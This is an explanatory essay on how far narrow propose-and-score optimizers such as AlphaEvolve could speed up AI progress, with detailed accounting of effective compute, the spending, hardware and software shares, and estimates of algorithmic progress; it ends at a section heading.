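# How Much of AI Progress Narrow Optimization Tools Can Speed Up

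## What a narrow optimizer is and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for several reasons. Developers spend more on computing each year, chips deliver more computation per dollar, engineers get programs to run faster on those chips, and researchers find better training methods and better data. Some of this work takes judgement about what to try and why, while some is closer to tuning, which means making a change, measuring the result, and keeping the change if the score improves. Software can already do a fair amount of the tuning without a person checking each result.

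A narrow optimizer is a system that proposes candidate solutions to one specified problem, scores them automatically and keeps the best. How much of AI progress could such tools speed up?

Many accounts of very fast AI progress assume a general autonomous agent that chooses its own research problems and does the whole job of a human researcher. AI research could become much faster before such an agent is built, or without one, if narrow tools can deliver most of the progress. If they can deliver only a little, a large speedup requires something more general.

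*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is an early statement of the optimistic view. Drexler argues that AI research is a collection of loosely coupled technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and that none of them requires universal competence. If advances in AI automate human tasks one after another, they will also automate these research tasks, and AI progress can then speed up further progress without any self-improving agent.

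That argument covers more than narrow optimizers. Drexler's list of services includes interpreting what a client wants and suggesting how to build it, and no program can score those by itself. Drexler was more cautious about automated search, which in 2019 still required "human definition of search spaces", and expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, fairly narrow search could "greatly accelerate" the testing and integration of ideas that people had come up with. The size of the speedup depends on what the tools do and how progress is measured.

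### The propose-and-score loop

In an invented example, an engineer wants to speed up a program that adds up a large table of numbers in 100 milliseconds. The engineer gives an optimizer the program, a timer and the correct total.

The optimizer generates three rewrites and runs each one. Reading the table column by column takes 140 milliseconds, and reading it in blocks of 64 rows takes 80. Skipping every other row takes 50 but produces the wrong total, so it scores zero. The optimizer keeps the 64-row version and tries other block sizes. Blocks of 32 rows take 88 milliseconds, 128 rows take 72, and 256 rows take 91, so it keeps 128. Several more rounds bring no improvement, and the search stops with a program about 1.4 times as fast as the original. It got there without anyone needing to learn why 128 rows suit this chip.

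If the engineer had supplied only the stopwatch, the loop would have kept the candidate that skipped rows, a very fast program that computes the wrong thing. The score has to include everything the user cares about, because nothing else in the loop represents those goals. A suitable score is a checkable metric, meaning one that a program can compute for any candidate without human judgement.

Real systems follow the same steps with more components. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose the candidates. The user marks which parts of a program may change and writes a function that gives each candidate one or more scores. The system then puts an earlier program from a database into a prompt, along with a few others as inspiration. A language model writes an edit, the user's function runs and scores the edited program,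 and the system stores the program and its scores in the database. The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, because a search that builds only on the current best program can get stuck.

When Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolutionary part and repeatedly gave the model the same starting program, results got worse on both problems they tested. So the loop improves on what the language model achieves through repeated independent guesses.

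The search also takes computing time, and how much depends on how long one candidate takes to score. The stopwatch test above takes a fraction of a second. AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to score each candidate, and it needs thousands of candidates where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. At 100 hours each, a thousand candidates take 100,000 compute-hours. The user can reduce this total by setting up tests of increasing difficulty, so that weak candidates drop out before the longer tests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's announcement of the system, lists gains in data-centre scheduling, chip design and model training, all areas with an automatic score. Problems without an automatic score are outside the system's scope, which its developers call its main limitation.

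### Narrow in ability and narrow in task

People use "narrow" for two quite different properties, and the evidence means different things depending on which one they have in mind.

A system can be narrow in ability. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes a neural network that lays out computer chips. It starts from a blank grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It trains on blocks from earlier chips and gets better and faster with experience. Google has used its layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. But the network can only place components, so it could not take on another task, such as finding ways to shorten a training run.

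A system can also have a narrow task but broad knowledge. The models inside AlphaEvolve are general-purpose Gemini models that can write essays and answer questions about history. The whole system is narrow because a person fixes the problem and the scoring method before the search begins. Drexler makes the same distinction with machine translation. The task is tightly bounded (text in, text out), but a translator does it better with broad knowledge of chemistry, sport and human motives.

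Most of the recent evidence comes from general models working on narrow tasks. In a typical case, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), language-model agents edited training code, launched runs, read the measurements and tried again, without human intervention during the search. They improved all three starting recipes: one for a language model under a tight size limit, one for pretraining a small model on a fixed budget, and one for training an image classifier quickly without letting its accuracy fall below a set level. In each case, the task and the measure existed before the agents began.

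Results like these show which pieces of AI research can be scored by a metric, but not that a narrow system could have done the same work, because a general model with wide knowledge of machine learning proposed the edits. In the developers' tests, AlphaEvolve performed worse when it used only a single small language model, which suggests that this knowledge helped. By contrast, FunSearch, which evolved one short function at a time, had gained nothing from larger models.

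*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared language-model agents with older search algorithms at choosing hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer fixes before training starts. Each method tuned a small language model with the same compute budget. When the researchers specified in advance which settings could vary, the classical algorithms consistently did better, although they contain no knowledge of machine learning and only use earlier scores to pick the next numbers to try. Letting the agents rewrite the training code freely narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with strong models from early 2026. A hybrid of the two approaches got the best result, and a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters was enough for it.

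So a narrow optimizer can do a lot once a person has listed the settings to tune. But a fixed list leaves out anything nobody thought to include. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that researchers choose architectures, loss functions and training schedules together, from a far richer space of options than such lists describe. The tuning study also covers only one small model, so its findings may not hold for AI research in general.

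Which property matters depends on the concern. Evidence like AlphaEvolve bears directly on whether fast progress requires systems that set their own research goals, since a person set the goal every time. It is much less useful for showing that fast progress is possible without highly capable general models, because AlphaEvolve already uses a general model.

### Measuring progress in units of compute

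To say what share of progress a tool could speed up, one needs a unit of progress. The usual choice is computation.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by showing it text, having it predict what comes next, and changing the numbers to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text that developers kept out of training, so lower is better. It is a convenient checkable metric, but a model with low loss is not necessarily useful.

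More training compute reliably gives better models, and this regularity lets researchers put unlike improvements on one scale. Ten percent more correct answers on a mathematics test and ten percent lower loss have no obvious exchange rate. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

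1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train with the same compute C, this time with the improvement, and measure the new performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the new performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Each training run has to use its compute as well as possible, or the ratio will partly reflect poor planning.

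Researchers can rarely carry out the third step exactly, so Davidson and colleagues often settle for a lower bound. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that can use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. Toolformer is still not as good in general as a model with 20 times the compute, because a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with prose, while extra training tends to help with nearly everything. A compute-equivalent gain is always specific to a particular test, family of models and scale.

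Effective compute builds on the same idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. To count progress over time, one measures that gain from a chosen starting date. Suppose a developer trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, and software has become four times as efficient since the starting date. The run then counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, because the old software would have needed that much to produce an equally good model. "Software" here includes algorithms, data and training practice. Epoch AI avoids calling the gain "algorithmic progress", the common name, because much of it may come from data.

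The unit has weak spots. An improvement may be worth more in large training runs than in small ones, and then no single multiplier describes it. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can look like a huge saving because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI notes that it does not give a developer a more capable model than the same compute would already have bought. Effective compute also says nothing about cheaper ways of running a model after training. It remains the most workable common scale, and it splits neatly into the sources of progress:

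effective compute = spending on chips × price-performance × low-level efficiency × software efficiency

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of chips buys. Low-level efficiency covers gains from running the same computation faster or cheaper on given hardware, as in the table-of-numbers example. The first three factors determine how much training compute a developer gets, and the fourth determines how much the developer can achieve with it. Because the factors multiply, a ten percent improvement in any one raises the total by ten percent.

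An estimate of how much narrow optimizers could speed up AI progress then depends on how large each source of progress is, how much of it the optimizers could speed up, and by how much.

Reach is the fraction of a source's yearly gain that a narrow optimizer could produce or speed up. If a source doubles twice a year, and one of those doublings comes from work with a checkable metric, its reach is one half. If an optimizer then makes that work go twice as fast and the rest is unchanged, the source doubles three times a year, so it grows by a factor of eight instead of four.

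It is easy to overstate how much narrow optimizers speed up the part of AI progress they can reach. AlphaEvolve cut one low-level tuning job from months to days. The source of progress that job belongs to grows faster as a whole only if such jobs were limiting it and more gains of the same kind remain to be found.

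## Dividing progress among spending, hardware and software

Published trends rarely report low-level efficiency separately, so to find out how much each source of progress delivers, one usually works with three factors instead of four:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × software progress

Each term is a yearly multiplier, and together the terms still include low-level efficiency. Training compute counts the operations that chips perform, so an engineer who gets more operations per second from the same chips increases the training compute that a given budget buys. That gain falls under hardware, as training compute beyond what spending and chip prices would predict.

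Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives figures for the first two terms. The cost of training has been growing by 3.5× a year, and chip performance per dollar by 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two gives an expected growth in training compute of about 5.2× a year, close to the 5× that Epoch AI measures.

The agreement is reassuring, but it is a loose check because the series cover different periods. The compute figure starts in 2020 and follows the top language models. The price-performance figure starts in 2023 and uses constant 2025 dollars, while the cost figure has no stated starting year. Price-performance also moves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending, so the 1.49× average may not match the growth in any single year. Rounding could mask a low-level gain of several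 percent a year, and the mismatch of periods could mask a larger one.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same identity with longer-run rates. It puts hardware growth at 1.5× a year, based on six decades of data, and investment growth at 2.5× a year, based on the last decade. Its estimate for effective compute growth, which it calls conservative, is about 10× a year, leaving about 2.7× a year for software.

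The split also depends on which compute is measured. Epoch AI's 5× is for the largest language-model training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5× a year since 2024. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, that implies chip spending has grown only about 1.7× a year, and a split based on chip sales would give software a larger share. The calculations below use the training-run figures because effective compute is a measure of training.

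### Why the shares need logarithms

Suppose software progress is 3× a year, which was the most common estimate for a long time. Effective compute then grows by 3.5 × 1.49 × 3, or about 15.6× a year. How much of that growth comes from software?

The percentage increases in spending, price-performance and software efficiency can't be added to get the growth in effective compute, because the three factors multiply. Spending grew by 250%, price-performance by 49% and software efficiency by 200%, which add up to 499%, but effective compute grew by about 1,460%. The difference can't be attributed to any single factor.

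Applying the factors one at a time does not work either, because software's share then depends on the order. Suppose effective compute starts at one unit. If software comes first, it raises the total from 1 to 3 and accounts for 14% of the year's growth. If it comes last, it raises the total from 5.2 to 15.6 and accounts for 71%. Software triples effective compute in both cases, so neither percentage can be its share.

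Logarithms solve this because they turn a product into a sum:

log(15.6) = log(3.5) + log(1.49) + log(3)

A source's log share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. In base 2, each logarithm is a number of doublings. Spending supplies 1.807 doublings a year, hardware price-performance 0.575 and software 1.585, for a total of 3.97. The shares are therefore about 46% for spending, 14% for hardware and 40% for software. They do not depend on the order of the factors. If the rates hold, the shares are also the same over any period, because each source's doublings grow in proportion to time.

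Log shares are also useful for estimating how much narrow optimizers could speed up AI progress. If a tool doubled the speed of software progress, software would contribute another 1.585 doublings a year, and total progress would be 40% faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly calculates how much of the growth in AI "time horizons" comes from software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli uses software progress of about 3.6× a year (1.27 in natural logarithms) and compute growth of 4.5× a year. The software share is then 1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46, with a range of 0.31 to 0.71. With software rates from two other sources, the share is 0.40 and 0.52.

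A log share attributes part of progress to one source, but it does not show what would happen if that source stopped. Spending on computing also funds the experiments researchers use to find better software, so a freeze in spending would probably slow software progress too.

### How fast software improves

Researchers can look up training cost and chip performance, or at least estimate them directly, but they have to infer software progress. They usually estimate how much better models became, subtract what the growth in compute would explain, and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured growth in capital and labour doesn't explain. A residual also includes every error in the other measurements, so if researchers underestimate the compute behind a model, they will overestimate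 software progress.

The 3× figure comes from Anson Ho and other researchers, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for the prediction error, or loss:

loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

Here N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The terms q_N and q_D stand for software quality. A higher q_D, for instance, makes a given dataset work like a larger one. The researchers let both terms grow exponentially with the calendar year and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the data.

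They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or 2.8×, a year. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64× a year down to 1.5×. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the original analysis, had a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, which widened when the researchers updated their data. The study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it ends in 2023, so it is best read as a record of past progress.

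For later models, the obstacle is finding a yardstick that lasts. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining results for 179 models on 38 overlapping benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its software. The estimate takes two steps. To find k, the capability that extra compute buys, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three generations of its LLaMA family gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model and see how fast it rose among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k turns this back into compute, and exp(0.297 / 0.168)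 is about 6, so software progress comes out at 6× a year.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Each LLaMA generation contributes only four models, and the estimates are 5× a year with k from the first generation, 4× with the second, and 20× with LLaMA 3.1. A low k means that more compute adds little capability, so software must account for more of the observed improvement. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest change in k changes the result a lot. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low k from LLaMA 3.1 and trusted it less, but had no strong reason to drop it.

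In February 2026 Ho surveyed the available estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter and offered a personal best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2× and 50×. The guess is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons at length. Ho did not derive it from a formula. The argument for "several times a year" is that different methods all give that result. This agreement is decent evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because nearly all the methods rely on similar records of released models and share their gaps.

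### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

A simpler method, which needs no equations, is to pick a capability level, find the model that reaches it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through the falling compute requirement. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Across capability levels, the median fall in required compute was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected a fall of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

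Trend lines drawn through only a few points can give implausible results. Ho's survey in Epoch AI's newsletter gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a full year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Grok 4 probably used much more compute than was necessary to reach that level.

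However, even a perfectly measured catch-up rate would be the wrong number to use in the identity, because it measures how quickly an existing capability gets cheaper. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can use distillation, but neither advantage helps anyone build a model better than all existing ones.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell about 8,000-fold. But improvements shared by the whole field over roughly the same period accounted for only a 7.5-fold drop. The rest came from particular developers and models that were unusually efficient.

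The falling price of using AI is a separate measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. When they looked only at openly downloadable models, where competition leaves little profit margin, and divided out cheaper hardware, the fall was about 3× a year. That is similar to the older training estimate, but it concerns running a finished model, while the identity concerns training one.

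### Developers with better software choose different amounts of compute

The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assigns the same software quality to every developer in a given year. In reality, software quality differs between developers, and Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that ignoring this could badly distort the result. Random differences would only add noise. But developers test their software in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use, so the differences are probably not random.

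The bias can go either way. If developers with better software also use more data, the fit attributes the whole improvement to data, because the equation includes data but not differences in developers' software quality. This overstates the effect of data and leaves less improvement to be attributed to time, so the estimate of software progress is too low. But if a developer with excellent software can release the leading model using a modest dataset and sees no reason to pay for more, while a weaker rival tries to compensate with more data, the fit understates the effect of data and the estimate of software progress is too high.

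Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting true progress at 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The exponent β in the loss equation, which measures how much extra data helps, gives a hint about which case applies. Experiments that avoid the problem by holding the software fixed put β at about 0.37, while the historical fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of software progress has β in its denominator, so a β nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole 2.8×, software progress would shrink to about 1.12× a year and its share of the total to about 7%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass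 argument, since the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways, and Ho's team had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. The error seems unlikely to be a full ninefold, but the usual uncertainty intervals are too narrow because they do not include this kind of error.

To correct for this, Mertens and colleagues let developers differ by giving each major developer, and each size class of smaller ones, its own constant in the regression. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as the small developers used for comparison. After this adjustment, shared progress was still 7.5×. That is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, which is close to the older figure. Nearly all of the gain appears between the first and second periods, and almost none between the second and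 third.

Including a constant for each developer also does not fully answer Whitfill's objection. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. If a developer picks the size of each run after seeing how well its latest methods work, the same bias can arise among its own models.

The same study's headline result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Much of the apparent conflict with a software share of 40% or more comes from the choice of models. The best early model in the data is Llama 2 70B, and the best late one is GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 5,000 times as much training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have produced only about 13× between their releases. Setting 7.5× for software against 5,000× for compute gives software a log share of 19%,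 but the 5,000× depends on which models the dataset happened to contain and on outside guesses about GPT-4.5's size, so it should not replace the trend figure.

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old and new designs side by side and extrapolated to algorithmic progress of about 2.1× a year. This rate depends heavily on the amount of compute and on the older design chosen for comparison.

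### The shares at different rates of software progress

With spending fixed at 3.5× and price-performance at 1.49×, the split depends only on the software rate. The table adds a low case of 1.57× for software, close to the 1.58× and 1.61× that *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives for small training runs, excluding gains from better data.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Spending | Hardware | Software |
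|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 8.2× | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| 3× | 15.6× | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| 10× | 52× | 32% | 10% | 58% |

Spending contributes the same 1.8 doublings a year in every row, and its share falls only because the total grows. A reader who doubts the software estimate can therefore still rely on the doublings for spending and hardware. The hardware share is the most stable, staying between 10% and 19% while the software rate varies more than sixfold.

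Software accounts for more than half of the total only if its multiplier exceeds training compute's, which is about 5.2×. Ho's guess of 10× is above that and the historical 3× is below it, so it is unclear whether software or compute contributes more. At the ends of Ho's range, 2× and 50×, software's share would be 30% and 70%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses 5× for compute and 2× to 6× for algorithms, which gives software a share of 30% to 53%.

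Here, 3× and 10× are sensible central cases. The 1.57× case excludes data, which the definition of software progress includes, so it is better treated as a deliberately low bound. One reason to take the 10× case seriously is that nearly all of this evidence comes from models released by 2025, before the unusually fast fall in pretraining loss during 2026.

### How the split goes wrong

One improvement can easily be counted under two headings, especially if it involves utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* provides figures that illustrate this. Training the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672. From the higher estimate, the cost fell by a factor of about 74. The price of computing power had fallen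 by a factor of roughly 10, and the new run needed about a third as many operations. That leaves a factor of about 2.5, most plausibly from better utilization, although the inputs are so uncertain that the true remainder could be close to nothing.

These three factors multiply to 75, close to the actual cost reduction of 74×. Now suppose one analyst measures hardware progress as the fall in the cost of an operation actually performed. That figure includes utilization and comes to 10 × 2.5 = 25. Another analyst measures software progress as the saving in running time on a fixed chip, which also includes utilization and comes to 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. Both measurements are reasonable, but multiplying them counts utilization twice and gives a cost reduction of almost 190×. Analysts can avoid this by reserving "software" for reductions in the number of operations needed and counting everything that makes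 operations faster or cheaper as hardware, either as price-performance or as low-level efficiency.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training datasets have grown by about 2.5× a year. This growth is already part of training compute, because training on more text takes more operations. Counting it as a fourth factor in the identity would be the same mistake. Only an improvement in the quality or use of data counts as software.

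When developers tune their models to a benchmark, scores rise faster than general ability, and the excess is counted in the residual as software progress. Suppose software really improved by 1.5× in a year, while tuning lifted scores by as much as a doubling of compute would. An analyst would measure 3× and attribute 40% of total progress to software, when the right answer is 20%. Mertens and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11× instead of 7.5×, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186× instead of 41×. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. A model trained for mathematics may really be better at it, but the gain does not carry over to everything else that extra compute would improve. Ho thinks this problem should lower estimates of software progress only slightly, because models generalize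 to some extent beyond the tests.

Post-training compute is probably the most serious gap in the data for recent models. Developers publish little about it, so most databases record only pretraining compute. Suppose effective compute grows by 15.6× in a year, with training compute supplying 5.2× and software 3×. If half of the new model's compute went into post-training, and its predecessor used almost none, recorded compute grows by only 2.6×. Software then appears to have supplied 6× instead of 3×, and its share of progress appears to be 65% instead of 40%.

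Leaving out post-training leads to the opposite error. An estimate based on pretraining loss, like the 3× figure, leaves out the gains from methods that developers apply afterwards. In the survey for Epoch AI, Ho cites a gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers also move resources between the stages. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. An analysis of pretraining alone would miss OpenAI's spending on post-training and much of the resulting gain.

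## Dividing the software gains further

A narrow optimizer works on one specified problem, so we need to know which changes produced a yearly software gain of 3× or 10× to estimate how much of it the optimizer could reach. Researchers have studied this with two sets of experiments and one rough accounting, and at first sight the answers conflict. One set of experiments attributes most of the progress to a single architecture change in 2017, and the other attributes most of it to better training data.

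### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, whose retraining experiments gave the rate of 2.1× a year mentioned above, began with a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and the usual modern components. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, which lets each word in a text draw directly on every word before it. The researchers swapped one component at a time for its predecessor, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

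Most components saved little. The modern way of encoding word order gave a 1.44× saving, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17×. The choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. The biggest savings were 1.67× from AdamW, the rule most developers use to update a model's parameters, and 1.87× from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range.

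These savings also overlap. Multiplying the individual figures for four of the changes predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, they measured only 1.33×. An old component performs worse among parts designed for its successor than it did in its original system, so multiplying published improvements together will overestimate the total.

### Gains that grow with compute

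Small gains like these can't explain the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that the usual 3× estimate implies. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

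LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal shows that its efficiency advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

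Such a change is called a scale-dependent innovation, and its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. The four modern components did not behave this way. Reverting all four changed the exponent from 0.093 to 0.089, which the researchers treat as practically no difference. Taken literally, though, that gap would nearly double the components' compute-equivalent gain between 10¹⁶ FLOP and 2023 training budgets.

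Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. The Kaplan rule of 2020 put most of any extra compute into a bigger model, while the Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases model size and data about equally. The two rules give similar results at small scale but diverge as scale grows. By the paper's formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

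Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360×:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |

An earlier version of the paper gave a total of over 20,000×, which still appears in Ho's survey for Epoch AI and in Forethought's 2026 research note, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The statistical estimate of 22,000× is about 6.5 times the current total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into pieces for a model) and many small innovations could account for the difference, or that their exponents are slightly wrong.

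The result depends heavily on the exponents, because it extrapolates from experimental runs of at most roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to budgets 100,000 times as large. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still fitting the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

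The log shares vary much less across that range than the total does. If the other two factors stay the same, the scale-invariant changes supply 15% of the gain at the low end and 9% at the high end. The finding that two changes account for most of the measured progress is therefore more reliable than the figure of 3,360×.

Even the 12% may be too high for the scale-invariant changes. Gundlach and colleagues measured only part of the 2.6× and took the rest, a factor of 2, from other papers on mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, but run only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so they can have many parameters without using much compute. Using one factor of 2 at every scale assumes that their advantage stays the same. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the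 advantage of a given design grows with compute. For one design, they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. In their test, a model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token matched a "dense" model, which uses all 6.1 billion of its parameters for every token, after both had trained on the same trillion tokens.

If 7× replaces the factor of 2, and mixture-of-experts counts as scale-dependent, the scale-invariant share falls to about 3%. This calculation applies a 2025 design to a history that ends in 2023, so it exaggerates the correction. It still shows that an improvement can look scale-invariant only because nobody has tested it over a wide enough range of scales.

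### Whether many small changes can add up

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is strong evidence that small refinements can add up to large gains, whereas the table suggests that gains come mostly from a few large changes. Magic, a small AI developer, made its pretraining 505 times as compute-efficient between late 2024 and September 2026. The company had started with a few big bets, but it attributes the result to tens of changes to architecture, training objective, data selection and the rule for updating parameters. The pace increased, with successive versions bringing gains of 1.9×, 11× and 24×.

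Part of Magic's 505× gain was catching up. Its 2024 recipe was 5.6 to 24 times less efficient than the leading openly downloadable models Magic used for comparison, so roughly a quarter to a half of the gain, measured on a log scale, only brought it level with them. The remaining factor of 21 to 90 is still far more than the 1.33× that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four standard components. The two results do not contradict each other, because Magic's figure includes better data, covers later years and applies to runs of around 10²⁴ FLOP. But the history up to 2023 is a poor guide to how much a long series of modest changes can deliver.

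### The same models can show fast progress or none

Scale-dependent innovations also make software progress harder to measure. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing but the amount of compute for seven years. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew tenfold in that time because the models were bigger, software measured against LSTMs would seem to have improved by about 39% a year, even though it hadn't changed since the switch.

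Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their gain over dense Transformers stays at 2×. Since the models are the same in both calculations, the difference comes entirely from the reference algorithm. A rate of software progress therefore has a definite meaning only when the reference is stated. Even a fully reliable forecast of 63% annual growth relative to LSTMs would not imply any improvement over the models developers already have.

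The figure is exactly zero only because mixture-of-experts is assumed to be worth 2× at every scale. If its advantage grows with scale, as Tian and colleagues found, the series would also show some progress against dense Transformers, though the extra gain would again come from compute.

It is less clear how much this distorts the 3× estimate. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the estimate is mostly an artefact of this effect. A commenter on the post objected that the underlying data include many Transformers of different years and sizes, so the statistical fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. The objection is right in principle, but compute and release date rise together so closely in the historical data that the fit can't separate their effects well. Ho, who led the original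 study, now thinks that much of the measured gain may have come from scaling up a handful of innovations.

### Varying the data as well

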